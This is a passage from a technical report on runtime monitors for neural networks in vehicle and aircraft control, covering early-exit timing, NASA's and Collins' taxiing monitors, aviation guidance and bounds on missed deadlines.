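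If harmless delays rarely last more than half a second, an alarm that triggers after ten late frames in a row would catch the ten-second attack with few false alarms. It would still miss isolated bad frames, including most of the original 50.

### Networks that stop early

Early-exit networks are the main exception to the rule that a network's own calculations take the same time for every image. In the designs relevant here, the network computes a confidence score after each stage and continues only if the score is below a threshold. A clear picture of a car may need two stages, while a picture of a partly hidden car may need all eight. The running time is therefore an indirect measure of how difficult the input was for the network.

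For any one image, a later exit usually gives a better prediction. But the images that reach later exits are usually harder, so their final predictions may be wrong more often than those of images that exit early. A monitor that compares different images relies on this difference in error rates.

Suppose that 80 per cent of images stop early and 2 per cent of those get wrong answers, as do 15 per cent of the rest. An alarm for every image that runs to the later stages would catch 30 of the 46 errors in every 1,000 images. This sensitivity of 65 per cent is far better than the 5 per cent in the previous example. But the alarm would go off for one image in five, and 85 per cent of the alarms would be for correct answers. It could trigger a second check, but that many false alarms would hardly justify a change of controller.

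Few studies have measured how running time relates to error. The survey covers attacks on early-exit networks in detail but gives no correlation between the two on ordinary inputs. The closest evidence comes from a study of an early-exit version of BERT, a network that processes text. Attacks designed only to cause wrong answers also slowed the network down, and the researchers traced the delay to confidence that rose and fell from layer to layer. This supports a link between errors and running time for one kind of hostile input, but doesn't show how often natural mistakes come with a delay.

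DeepSloth, an attack on early-exit image classifiers, made almost every image run past the early stages. When the attacker knew the network, accuracy also fell by 75 to 99 per cent. In tests of a split network, a small device ran the early stages and a remote server ran the rest. The attack raised the average time from 0.5 to about 11 ms on CIFAR-10, a set of small and fairly easy images, and from 7.4 to about 11 ms on the harder Tiny ImageNet.

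An alarm for long running times would be more useful on CIFAR-10 than on Tiny ImageNet. If the device's own time is negligible and the server route takes about 11 ms, then roughly 5 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 images needed the server, compared with two thirds of those from Tiny ImageNet. The same attack would therefore be harder to detect on Tiny ImageNet, where long running times are normal. For the same reason, a car's timing limit might work on an empty motorway but fail in a city, where ordinary images are harder to process.

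Engineers with access to the network can record the confidence at each stage directly. The stopping point depends only on those values, so the running time cannot contain more information about the answer than they do, and other programs on the computer make the running time less precise. Measuring it is mainly useful for a supplier's sealed component that reveals only its final output. When an early-exit network makes a confident mistake, it stops early and gives the wrong answer faster than usual, and neither signal detects the error.

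## Aircraft taxiing by camera: monitors that check what the network says

An ordinary network's confident mistakes arrive on time, so only a behaviour monitor, which examines the content of the output, can find them. Two teams, one at NASA and one at the avionics company Collins Aerospace, designed such monitors for steering an aircraft along a runway by camera. The Collins team started from a taxiing system made by Boeing.

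### Three minutes along a runway

In NASA's version, a camera on the right wing films the runway, and a network uses each image to estimate the cross-track error (the aircraft's distance from the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between its direction and the centreline). A simple controller uses these estimates to steer the front wheel while the aircraft rolls at a constant low speed. The team tested the system in the flight simulator X-Plane, where one trip down the runway takes about three minutes.

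Short delays matter less here than in a car on a motorway. One of NASA's rules limits the speed to 5 metres per second. At that speed, an aircraft pointing 10 degrees away from the centreline drifts sideways at 5 × sin 10°, or about 0.87 metres per second, and would take 14 seconds to get from the centreline to 40 feet (12.2 metres) away, the limit that NASA used for much of its analysis. The aircraft would therefore drift less than half a metre if the network hung for half a second, but it could pass the limit if the network output a wrong position for 15 seconds.

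### Searching the simulator for failures

Before deployment, the NASA team looks for conditions in which the system fails, using a statistical tool called SYSAI. He and Schumann, in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (2024), describe a loop of three steps:

1. The simulator runs one trip with chosen settings, such as the starting position, the time of day or the location of dirt on the lens.
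2. SYSAI records the result, for instance the largest cross-track error, and updates a model that predicts the result for untried settings.
3. It selects the next settings where a further trip would improve the model most, with a preference for the border between safe and unsafe trips.

The selection saves a lot of time, because trying every combination of ten values for each of four settings would take 10,000 trips, or about three weeks of simulation.

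*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) reports an earlier analysis that varied the aircraft's starting position and heading. Almost no trips stayed within 30 feet of the centreline, and about half stayed within 40 feet. Trips that began to the left of the line went better than those that began to the right.

The time of day mattered even more. The developers had trained the network on images from 9 a.m. Earlier in the morning the images were darker, and in the afternoon the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway that did not appear in the training images. After 2 p.m. the system effectively stopped working, which a timing monitor would not have revealed.

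Dirt on the lens was harmless in most places but dangerous near the horizon and near the front wheel, where the network probably looks for the painted line. He and Schumann also compared two networks. The one that performed better overall failed when dirt covered certain spots, while the other was less sensitive to dirt.

Each network's position estimates were also wrong on one side of the runway. Both networks still kept the aircraft close enough to the line because the controller compensated for the errors. A monitor that raised an alarm at every wrong estimate would have stopped many trips that were going well.

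### Rules with time limits

During operation, a program called R2U2 checks the system against a list of rules and controls a switch between the network and a fallback. The rules are formulas in temporal logic, a notation for stating when and for how long something is true. The table paraphrases some of the rules in the 2022 and 2024 papers.

| What R2U2 examines | Rule | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
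| Network's output | The heading error must not stay outside ±10 degrees for 2 seconds | A lasting wrong estimate, or an aircraft that is veering off |
| Network's output | The aircraft must not be far to the right and pointing further right for 10 seconds | An aircraft about to leave the runway |
| Network's output | The estimates must not stay constant for long | A frozen network or camera |
| Network's output | The estimates must not jump | Erratic estimates |
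| Network's output | The cross-track error must not oscillate | Weaving or vibration |
| Camera image | Brightness and blur must stay within limits | Darkness, fog or a dirty lens |
| Operating conditions | The local time must be between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m. | Light unlike that in the training images |
| The switch itself | It must not alternate often between the same two components | Unstable switching |

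The permitted hours seem to run too late in the day. Performance drops after 2 p.m., according to He and Schumann, and the 2022 analysis found it satisfactory only until about 1 p.m.

The rules themselves can contain errors. One formula in the 2022 paper reads

□((|*he*| > 10°) U[0 s, 9 s] (|*he*| ≤ 8°))

where *he* is the heading error, □ means "at all times" and U means "until". He and colleagues intend it to raise an alarm if a large heading error persists for more than about 10 seconds. By the usual definition of "until", however, the error must at every moment either be at most 8 degrees or stay above 10 until it falls to 8 or less. An error of 9 degrees meets neither condition, so it would raise an alarm at once. A formula that matches the intention is

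□(|*he*| > 10° → ◇[0 s, 9 s] (|*he*| ≤ 8°))

where ◇ means "at some time within". The 2024 list has a slip of its own, a rule whose description tells the system to switch from the first network to the first network. Such slips do little harm in a research paper, but in an aircraft the monitor's rules would need verification as much as the fallback does.

R2U2 can also combine uncertain evidence using a Bayesian network, a model that calculates the probability of a fault from several signs. For example, a blurred image, a jumping estimate and a dark sky might be harmless alone but together make a failure likely. The 2022 study by He and colleagues did not use this feature, and every rule on the 2024 list evaluates to true or false.

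None of the rules checks how often the network produces an output or how old that output is. The rule against constant estimates comes closest, since it would react if the network hung and the system kept repeating its last output. A network that was always half a second late would pass that rule because its estimates would still change. The oscillation rule might detect such a delay indirectly, since a controller that steers by old positions tends to overshoot and weave. But the 2024 design reads its signals once a second, so it cannot correctly measure any oscillation faster than one cycle every two seconds. Detecting vibration in the front wheel would take much more frequent readings.

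The larger gap is that R2U2 compares the network's position estimates with the navigation system's when the trip begins, but no rule on the list repeats the comparison later. If the estimate slowly drifted ten metres to one side, it would stay within its range and would not jump, and the controller would steer the aircraft off the centreline while the network's estimated error stayed near zero.

### A second network before the fallback

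When the active network breaks a rule, R2U2 first checks whether the other network suits the current conditions. For example, if dirt covers a spot that is critical for the first network, the second takes over. The switch selects the fallback only if neither network is suitable. The fallback could be dead reckoning, which estimates the aircraft's position from its last known position and its movement since then, or a stop and a call to a remote operator.

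Switching to another network keeps the aircraft taxiing but protects it less well than a verified fallback would. The evidence that the second network will work comes from simulated trips, and both networks might fail for the same reason, such as an afternoon shadow missing from both sets of training images.

In a 2023 version of the paper, He and Schumann propose preventing rapid switching by letting the second network take over only if the image has been blurred for 10 seconds and that network has been inactive for 20 seconds. They also describe a gradual handover, which avoids jerking the steering.

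The results concern the networks' weaknesses. None of the three papers reports how many failures R2U2 caught in a set of trips, how many false alarms it raised, or how long it took.

### Collins: locating the aircraft without the network

*Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) starts from the problem, stated in its abstract, that current methods cannot verify or certify aircraft systems with learned components. The Collins team did the work under Assured Autonomy, a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. The team gave its monitors their own estimates of the aircraft's position.

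Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes three monitors that estimate the cross-track error by conventional means:

- The GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's velocity readings over time. The system prefers this estimate.
- The computer-vision monitor finds the painted centreline by detecting edges and patterns. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or has the larger error, and it also corrects the GPS monitor's position.
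- The inertial monitor adds up acceleration readings, starting from the best earlier estimate. The system uses it only if the other two are unavailable.

The order makes sense because small errors accumulate. If the measured sideways velocity is wrong by a constant 0.05 metres per second, the estimated position is wrong by 3 metres after a minute. A constant acceleration error *b* grows into a position error of ½*bt*², so an error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces 4.5 metres after 30 seconds and 18 metres after a minute. The inertial monitor can therefore cover a short gap but not a whole trip.

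A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data. It is meant to help the system recover after the other monitors have slowed or stopped the aircraft.

Because these estimates do not come from the network, they could reveal the slow drift that NASA's rules would miss. They could also reveal the effects of a late output, since an aircraft can stray from the line when its network has stopped as well as when it is wrong. But a deadline monitor can detect a hung network within a fraction of a second, while an aircraft drifting at 0.87 metres per second takes about 3.5 seconds to move 3 metres.

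Cofer asks whether engineers can build monitors and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network. If conventional software can locate the aircraft, the network may seem unnecessary. The best answer is probably that the monitors' task is easier, because they need to establish only that the aircraft is safely on the runway, while the network has to steer it accurately.

### Slowing down before stopping

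The Collins system can issue three commands: normal, slow and halt. It chooses between them based on the aircraft's current position and where the aircraft would stop if it braked. This is a simple case of the recoverable set, with braking as the fallback.

Suppose the aircraft brakes at 1 metre per second squared. From 5 metres per second it needs 5²/(2 × 1) = 12.5 metres to stop, and if it points 10 degrees away from the centreline, it moves 2.2 metres sideways in that distance. From half the speed it needs 3.1 metres and moves about half a metre sideways. Slowing down therefore lets the aircraft stop on the runway from more positions. It also gives the network time to produce a better estimate and allows time for the monitors' uncertainty to fall.

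An aircraft that stops on a runway blocks it for others, so the team also aimed to minimise unnecessary stops. If an alarm is false, the slow command delays the aircraft, whereas a halt may create a new hazard.

To test the design, the team deliberately trained networks badly. One was trained only on morning images and then had to steer at 4 p.m., and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In the demonstrations, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Collins Aerospace published videos of the system with and without the monitors. The demonstrations are good evidence that the components work together, but Cofer doesn't report the number of trips, missed failures or unnecessary stops. The team also chose the fault in advance, and that fault does not affect GPS.

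The software that selects a monitor and issues the commands has stronger support than a demonstration. The team generated it from formal specifications, with a proof that it meets them. The proof covers the choice between estimates but not their accuracy. If glare or dirt affected the camera, for instance, the computer-vision monitor could fail together with the network.

### Inputs, activations and outputs

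The two taxiing systems use several kinds of behaviour monitor. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) sorts them by whether they check the network's inputs, internal activations or outputs.

An input monitor can reject an image before the network's result is used. NASA's dirt monitor uses a conventional algorithm to mark the blocked parts of the image. It then compares them with SYSAI's map of critical areas, calculates a risk score and checks whether the risk persists, so a speck in a harmless place doesn't stop the aircraft. Other input monitors use an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct familiar images and reconstructs unfamiliar ones badly. According to Schotschneider and colleagues, input monitors work well for obvious anomalies but have difficulty with subtler ones, such as rare environmental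 conditions.

Some monitors check a network's internal activations, the numbers its artificial neurons produce while computing an answer. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2019) proposed running the training data through the trained network again and storing the resulting patterns. During operation, the monitor checks whether each new pattern is close enough to a stored one, as measured by Hamming distance, the number of positions at which the two differ. For example, a monitor that watched 40 neurons and allowed a distance of 2 would raise an alarm if a pattern differed from every stored one in three or more positions.

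Another method records the lowest and highest value of each neuron during training and raises an alarm when a value later falls outside that range. Activations can also help find objects that a detector has missed, which is hard to do from the output because missed objects don't appear in it. Schotschneider and colleagues describe a monitor that does this for laser-scan detectors, and they found the earlier layers more informative than the last.

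Output monitors are the easiest to add because they need no access to the network's internals. Examples include NASA's limits on range and jumps and openpilot's alarm for an uncertain speed estimate. The main weakness of output monitors is that networks often give wrong answers with high confidence when the input is unfamiliar. Comparing the output with an independent measurement, as Collins does with GPS, avoids relying on that confidence.

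### Few error rates to compare

Schotschneider and colleagues conclude that no single monitor covers every risk. They list which faults each method addresses but do not give combined detection or false-alarm rates, so their survey does not show which kind works best.

Half of the 16 methods in their table were tested on MNIST (small images of handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (small images of everyday objects). Others were tested on street scenes or traffic signs. None of the methods monitors running time, and none was tested on aircraft. A high detection rate on digits is weak evidence that a monitor would work when there are shadows on a runway.

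Testing on realistic images would still leave out the controller. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021), an earlier survey, calls for monitoring that considers the whole robot and not only its perception. With NASA's two networks, for example, an alarm for a large error in the estimated position would count as correct in a test of single images, but on the runway it might stop an aircraft that the controller was keeping safely near the line.

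The longer the trip, the lower the false-alarm rate must be. A three-minute trip with one reading a second has 180 readings. If each reading has a 1 per cent chance of causing a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm during the trip is 1 − 0.99¹⁸⁰, or 84 per cent. To limit false alarms to at most one trip in a hundred, the rate would have to be about one in 18,000 readings. Conformal prediction is one way to set an alarm threshold from data, and a monitor for neural aircraft control uses it.

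### Computing time and the monitor's own delay

Monitors vary widely in how much computing power they need. He and Schumann describe R2U2's needs as minimal compared with the network's, and engineers can move R2U2 to a separate configurable chip. Schotschneider and colleagues warn that monitors of internal activations often need a lot of computing power, although one recent design for object detection added very little computation.

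Some output monitors have to run the network more than once. Monte Carlo dropout, for example, runs it repeatedly with different parts switched off at random and treats a wide spread of answers as a sign of uncertainty. Ten runs of a 25 ms network, one after another, would take 250 ms. If they shared a processor with the main network, the monitor could cause missed deadlines.

In NASA's design, waiting takes far longer than calculating. A monitor that reads its signals once a second may notice a fault up to a second late, and then has to wait until the fault has lasted long enough to count. For an aircraft that starts on the centreline and points just over 10 degrees away from it, the two rules for heading error give very different results:

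| Rule | Longest time to alarm | Sideways movement by then | Including the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error lasts 2 seconds | About 3 s | 2.6 m | 4.8 m |
| Error lasts 10 seconds | About 11 s | 9.5 m | 11.7 m |

The last column adds the 2.2 metres of sideways movement during braking. Both results are within the 12.2-metre limit, but the ten-second rule leaves only half a metre for drift while the switch and the brakes respond. Under that rule, an aircraft that started one metre off the line in the direction of its drift would cross the limit. Reading the signals ten times a second would save up to 0.9 seconds, much less than the eight seconds the shorter rule saves. However, the shorter rule would react to more of the brief disturbances that the controller could have corrected.

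### What aviation guidance asks for

Both taxiing systems follow F3269, a standard practice that the standards organisation ASTM International published in 2017 and revised in 2021. It applies the Simplex architecture to aircraft. Developers must treat the output of a complex function, such as a neural network, as untrustworthy even if its inputs are trustworthy. They must certify the monitor separately, and the fallback must be "assured", which means there is enough evidence that it was developed rigorously enough.

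Cofer says a practical aim of the standard is to let developers improve the network without recertifying the whole aircraft, if the US aviation regulator accepts the monitor and the architecture. NASA's switch from one network to another goes beyond the original scheme, which always switches to an assured component.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses the matter across a system's whole life, and its guidance is still developing. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists Issue 2 of its AI concept paper, from March 2024, and a proposed Issue 3, from 3 June 2026. EASA opened the proposal to comments for ten weeks and extended its scope to advanced automation and other techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

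EASA is also working on formal rules, and in November 2025 it responded to the EU's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026, but EASA's conference paper of September 2026 does not list one.

Under the 2021 edition of the guidance, which He and Schumann used, applicants decide whether their evidence about training and explainability is sufficient. If it is not, they must add measures to reduce the remaining risk, such as a runtime monitor with a fallback. Risk mitigation remains one of the framework's main parts, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). Developers must also define the operating conditions for which they designed the learned component. NASA's limits on time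 of day and image quality turn such a definition into rules a monitor can check.

For systems already in service, EASA suggests that authorities ask how the operator detects and manages degraded performance, changes in the data, cyber threats and unexpected behaviour. Late outputs could count as degraded performance, but EASA does not list them separately. EASA also wants a workable plan for alerts, override and recovery, and warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. A remote operator who takes over a stopped aircraft therefore needs a defined task and the means to carry it out.

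Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing has moved automated taxiing from simulation to demonstrations on a Cessna Caravan at NASA's Ames Research Center. The demonstrations were part of a joint project with EASA to establish what regulators should require of safety-related AI.

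## How many late outputs a control loop can tolerate

A taxiing aircraft can go half a second without output from its neural network and drift less than half a metre. A racing car or a balanced rod can tolerate only a much shorter gap. A busy computer can delay a large share of the network's outputs, and whether that is dangerous depends on how the late outputs are spaced and how close the system already is to its limits.

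### One network on two processors

Swami (2026), in *When Correct Outputs Aren't Enough*, ran the image classifier MobileNetV2 on the GPU and on the CPU of a small NVIDIA computer. The intended control loop needed ten outputs a second, so the deadline was 100 ms. In the hardest test, other programs kept the CPU 75 per cent busy, filled half the memory, used the disk and maintained four Bluetooth connections.

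| Processor | Mean, idle | Mean, full load | 99th percentile, full load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics processor | About 10.6 ms | About 10.6 ms | 10.9 ms |
| Central processor | 14.5 ms | 104.0 ms | 165.1 ms |

(One run in a hundred takes longer than the 99th percentile.)

On the central processor, the classifier competes with other programs for cores, cache and memory access, while the graphics processor has memory bandwidth reserved for it. The two versions also used different software and numerical precision, so contention may not explain the whole tenfold difference. The central processor's slowdown is better evidence of contention, because the mean time rose sevenfold when only the load changed.

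This is a single author's experiment on one board, published in a trade journal, although the code and raw results are public. The medical-device study mentioned earlier probably uses the same measurements, so the two should not count as independent evidence.

An accuracy test would have passed both versions, because it checks whether the predicted class is right regardless of when the prediction arrived. Swami also compared the classifier's probabilities with those from an idle machine, and none changed by more than 0.025. The late outputs were therefore practically the same as on-time ones, and a lateness alarm would have given no information about their quality.

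Averages can also hide late outputs. When the only added load was other programs keeping the central processor 75 per cent busy, the mean inference time was 73.7 ms. That is below the 100 ms deadline, but it doesn't show how many runs exceeded it. Under the full load, even the mean exceeded the deadline. Swami writes that one inference in a hundred is slow enough to break the loop, but according to a caption in the same article, the loaded processor's times cross the deadline at the 75th percentile, which means about one output in four was late.

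Swami proposes that a system should pass only if its outputs stay stable and its 99th percentile latency is within the deadline. This is better than testing the mean, but it still allows 360 late outputs an hour at ten outputs a second. If these are evenly spaced, the controller misses one cycle every ten seconds, which would have little effect on many systems, but if they are consecutive, it has no fresh output for 36 seconds.

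### What happens in a missed cycle

When an output is late, the controller still has to send a command to the motors or brakes, and the computer has to do something with the unfinished calculation. *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* (Xu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual options. The controller can hold its last command or send zero. The computer can abandon the calculation and start a new one in the next cycle, or it can finish, use the late result and skip the next calculation.

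An example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a rod's lean angle grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.72) every 0.2 seconds if nothing corrects it, which is roughly the rate for a toppling 60-centimetre rod. The angle then grows by a factor of *e*^0.25, or 1.284, in a 50 ms cycle. The controller normally halves the angle in each cycle, so at 4 degrees it sends a command that moves the rod back by 3.14 degrees per cycle, since 1.284 × 4 − 3.14 is about 2. The outputs stop after this command.

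| Missed cycles | Angle if the controller holds | Angle if it sends zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0° | 2.0° |
| 1 | −0.6° | 2.6° |
| 2 | −3.9° | 3.3° |
| 3 | −8.1° | 4.2° |

Holding the previous command is much better for a single miss, because that command still pushes the rod in the right direction. From the second miss on, holding is worse, because the command keeps pushing after the rod has passed the upright position.

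Using a late result can also increase the error. Suppose the controller holds its old command while it waits for a calculation that started when the rod was at 2 degrees. By the time the result arrives, the rod is at −0.6 degrees, and the command calculated for 2 degrees pushes it to −2.3. A command based on the current angle would have brought it to −0.3.

Late results can still be useful if the controller is designed for the delay. Xu and colleagues simulated a small racing car that used estimates from two networks to come to a stop. The onboard network took 20 ms and had an error of 43 per cent. A larger network on a remote computer had an error of 21 per cent, but it took 100 ms to run and its data took another 100 ms to travel. The tracking error, on the study's own scale, was 113.6 with the onboard network alone, 41.0 with the remote one alone and 27.4 with both. Xu and colleagues calculated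 the controller's settings from equations that included these known delays, but when an output is unexpectedly late, the controller uses it as if it were current.

A computer cannot keep finishing every calculation if it is too slow on average. If a calculation takes 104 ms on average and a new input arrives every 100 ms, the computer falls another 4 ms behind each cycle. After 25 cycles, or about 2.5 seconds, every output is a full cycle late. The computer then has to abandon or skip some calculations to catch up.

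### Bounding the effect of missed deadlines

Weakly hard constraints specify which patterns of missed deadlines a system may have. The usual form allows at most *m* misses in any *K* consecutive cycles. With *m* = 1 and *K* = 3, for example, at least two on-time outputs must separate any two late ones. Xu and colleagues count the deadlines met, so they would write this constraint as 2 out of 3. A simpler but weaker form limits only the number of misses in a row, so a limit of one still allows every second output to be late.

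Xu and colleagues calculate how far a machine can stray from its ideal path under such a constraint. Their model has a state *x*, which might contain a car's sideways position and heading, and a command *u*:

*x*[*k* + 1] = Φ*x*[*k*] + Γ*u*[*k*]

Φ describes how the state changes without a command, and Γ describes the command's effect. If the controller meets its deadline, the next command is *u*[*k* + 1] = −*Kx*[*k*], where *K* now stands for the controller's settings. After a miss, the next command is *u*[*k*] again if the controller holds, or 0 if it sends zero. Each pattern of hits and misses therefore produces its own path τ, whose deviation from the ideal path is

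Dev(τ, τ_ideal) = max *d*(τ[*k*], τ_ideal[*k*]), for *k* from 0 to *H*

where *d* is a distance and *H* the number of cycles examined. The system is safe if the deviation stays below a chosen limit for every permitted pattern.

A hundred cycles have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sequences of hits and misses, and even a strict constraint leaves far too many to check one by one. The most precise of the researchers' three methods follows every permitted pattern for a short stretch, such as 16 cycles, draws a box around all the states the system could have reached, and starts the next stretch from that box. It keeps separate boxes for different numbers of misses in progress, because otherwise the analysis could permit another miss when the system had just reached its limit. The boxes also contain states the system cannot reach, so the calculated bound may be too high, but for the given model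 it is never too low.

One of the four benchmarks is an F1Tenth car, a one-tenth-scale racing car with a control cycle of 20 ms. The controller abandons a late calculation and sends zero. The deviation limit is 0.01 in the model's units.

| Misses allowed in a row | Stability measure (stable below 1) | Bound on deviation | Proven to stay within 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.944 | 0.0070 | Yes |
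| 2 | 0.959 | 0.0169 | No |

The car is stable in both cases, so it eventually returns to its path. But stability does not limit how far it strays first, and a car that leaves its lane for half a second may hit something. An engineer could not use the second bound to approve two misses, though the bound doesn't prove that they are dangerous, since it may be an overestimate.

The other benchmarks are an electrical circuit, an electric steering motor and an aircraft's pitch control. Holding the last command usually gave lower bounds than sending zero. With up to three misses in a row, the aircraft's bound was 82.4 with holding and 161.6 with zero. For the steering motor with up to two misses in a row, however, sending zero gave the lowest bound from all 100 starting states tested, though holding matched it from 95. Letting a late calculation finish never gave the lowest bound. None of the four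 systems diverges without control as the rod does, so these results are a poor guide to balancing tasks.

The analysis also depends on a guarantee that the computer will never exceed the permitted number of misses. The overloaded processor in Swami's test had no such guarantee. A timing monitor can provide one by counting misses and switching to the fallback when they reach the permitted number, provided the calculation includes the switching time.

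The calculation also assumes that the controller receives the correct state whenever it meets its deadline. This second assumption matters more for neural networks. Xu and colleagues analyse estimation errors separately and describe the combined effect of late and inaccurate outputs as an open problem.

### Why the same miss can be harmless or dangerous

Because this model is linear, the bound is proportional to the initial distance from the target. If the F1Tenth car started at 59 per cent of the distance used in the test, its bound for two misses would fall from 0.0169 to 0.01. The number of misses the car can tolerate therefore depends on how far it is from the target when they begin.

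Xu and colleagues write that "not all deadline misses are created equal". A miss during steady driving may have little effect, but the same miss may be serious during a manoeuvre that needs large, rapid corrections. They argue that engineers should judge rare overruns by their effect on the whole system's safety instead of treating each one as a failure.

The rod shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that the fallback controller can recover it from any angle up to 10 degrees, and that switching and the fallback's first response together take 60 ms. If the controller sends zero during missed cycles, the time left from an angle *x* is 0.2 × ln(10/*x*) seconds. By the time-budget inequality, the decision module can wait for *n* missed cycles only if

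*n* × 0.05 + 0.06 < 0.2 × ln(10/*x*)

| Angle when the outputs stop | Time left | Missed cycles the system can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| 2° | 0.32 s | 5 |
| 3° | 0.24 s | 3 |
| 4° | 0.18 s | 2 |
| 5° | 0.14 s | 1 |
| 6° | 0.10 s | 0 |

At 6 degrees, switching at the first missed deadline is too late, because the 50 ms wait and the 60 ms switch take 110 ms in total and only 102 ms are available. A monitor that raised the alarm 40 ms into the cycle would leave just enough time to switch. Without such an early alarm, the decision module would have to switch based on the angle alone, before the angle reached about 5.8 degrees. Beyond 7.4 degrees, even an immediate switch would fail.

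A fixed limit on misses is too lax at some rod angles and too strict at others. If the decision module always waits for five misses, a rod that starts at 5 degrees will be at almost 24 degrees when the fallback begins to act. A module that always switches at the first miss will abandon the network even when the rod is at 2 degrees and there are more than 0.2 seconds to spare.

Switching to the fallback after too few misses can cause many unnecessary switches. The network in the earlier example produces 20 outputs a second, one in a thousand of them late, and half of all late outputs are followed by another. Switching at the first miss would bring in the fallback 36 times an hour, while waiting for five misses in a row would bring it in about twice an hour. If the rod spends 99 per cent of its time near 2 degrees and the rest near 5, and the limit changes with the angle, the fallback would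 take over about 2.6 times an hour and would still be in time at 5 degrees.

This estimate assumes that late outputs are equally likely at every angle. On the road, they may be more common when they are most dangerous, because a crowded junction can both slow the tracker and require hard braking.

The limit depends on the policy for missed cycles as well as the angle. If the controller in the earlier example holds its last command instead of sending zero, the rod swings past upright and reaches −8.1 degrees after three misses. The fallback can then no longer respond in time, so the system can tolerate only two misses from 2 degrees instead of five. An engineer who changes the policy has to recalculate the limit.

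### The case for a fixed count

The main argument for fixed counts is that they are easier to verify. A simple state machine can represent a weakly hard constraint. A limit of three consecutive misses needs only four states, one for each number of misses from zero to three since the last on-time output. A program can combine this machine with a model of the plant and check the permitted patterns of misses. The runtime monitor needs little more than a counter, which is easy to test and does not depend on any sensor.

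A limit that varies with the angle needs a reliable measurement of the angle while the network is producing no output, and old data can make the limit unsafe. For example, if a reading of 3 degrees is 90 ms old and the rod has been falling since then, the true angle is about 4.7 degrees, and the system can tolerate one miss instead of three. The decision module must therefore account for the age and error of the measurement, which makes it more complicated and harder to verify.

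Fixed patterns also let engineers plan misses in advance. Xu and colleagues tested five automotive controllers on a shared processor that could run only two of them in each 20 ms period, so at least three had to miss each period. They first looked for patterns that each controller could tolerate, then for a schedule that satisfied all five. With stretches of 15 cycles, the box method's bounds were too pessimistic for them to find a schedule. With stretches of 18 cycles they found one, but the box method took 394 times as long as a statistical method, which also produced a safe schedule. The statistical method tests random patterns until there is enough confidence that at least 99 per cent of patterns stay within the bound.

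The researchers then calculated each system's exact path under that schedule, so the final result does not rest on the statistics. They could do this only because they knew in advance which deadlines each controller would miss. If contention causes the misses, nobody knows the pattern beforehand, and a bound that holds for 99 per cent of random patterns may not cover a long stall.

Dividing the angles into a few bands and verifying a fixed miss count for each seems better than either extreme. For the rod, the decision module could wait for five misses up to 2.1 degrees, two misses up to 4.4 degrees and one miss up to 5.7 degrees, and use the fallback at any larger angle. Each band needs only one calculation, at its upper edge. The approach still depends on the 10-degree limit, which engineers have to establish for the real machine and its fallback.

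The limits may also have to change with the surroundings. A delay that is harmless on a wide, empty road may be unacceptable beside a wall, even if the computer and the car behave identically. Xu and colleagues describe SOTERIA, a framework that combines bounds on delay with a simulated model of the controller, the machine and its environment.

### Delayed and frozen images on a real track

Few experiments test how a behaviour monitor responds when a real vehicle's processing is late. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a DonkeyCar, a small self-driving model car, on an indoor track about 20 metres long. The latency test introduced variable processing delays and temporarily froze the camera feed. Other tests darkened or blurred the images or disturbed the steering and throttle commands.

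A network used one camera image to predict whether the car would be close enough to its intended path up to 50 steps later. Its average score for separating safe from unsafe cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.944 in normal driving and 0.756 in the latency test.

This drop could occur even if the delay did not affect how accurately the network processed its images. The network had learned what usually happens after a given view when the controller receives images on time. If the controller acts on a frozen image, the same view can lead to a different outcome. The car may also reach places that were rare in the training data.

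Mao and colleagues built two monitors to detect abnormal conditions. One measured how badly an autoencoder reconstructed the camera images. The other combined 12 measurements of the steering commands and of a second network's uncertainty about how the scene would develop. On the same scale, this is how well each separated the disturbed runs from normal ones:

| Monitor | Latency test | Steering and throttle disturbance |
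|---|---|---|
| Image reconstruction | 0.809 | 0.813 |
| Steering and predicted motion | 0.558 | 0.669 |
| Both combined | 0.810 | 0.843 |
| The safety network's own confidence | 0.557 | 0.537 |

The image monitor did better in the latency test, although each delayed or frozen image looked normal. The researchers suggest that the delay made the car drive badly until the camera saw unfamiliar views. The steering monitor's weak result is surprising because three of its twelve measurements track how long the steering stays constant, as it might when the images freeze. The other nine may have masked that signal.

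If the explanation is right, the image monitor detected an effect of the delay, after the car had begun to stray. It also averages its error over 100 images, which would take five seconds at 20 images a second, so a moderate change affects the score only gradually. A simple timing monitor could detect a missing image within a cycle or two, and could detect a repeated image just as quickly if it checked capture times.

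The monitors helped correct the safety network's overconfidence. In the latency test, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.259 to 0.127. That would give a decision module a more realistic estimate of the danger, though Mao and colleagues did not connect the monitors to a fallback controller. They also do not state how long the delays were, so readers cannot tell how many missed cycles the car tolerated.

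Running all the calculations from scratch took 525 ms per prediction. Mao and colleagues therefore suggest running only the safety prediction, which takes about 15 ms, in the control loop and updating the monitors' scores separately, for example once every ten images.

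## A pendulum and a rover with two isolated domains: switching to a verified controller

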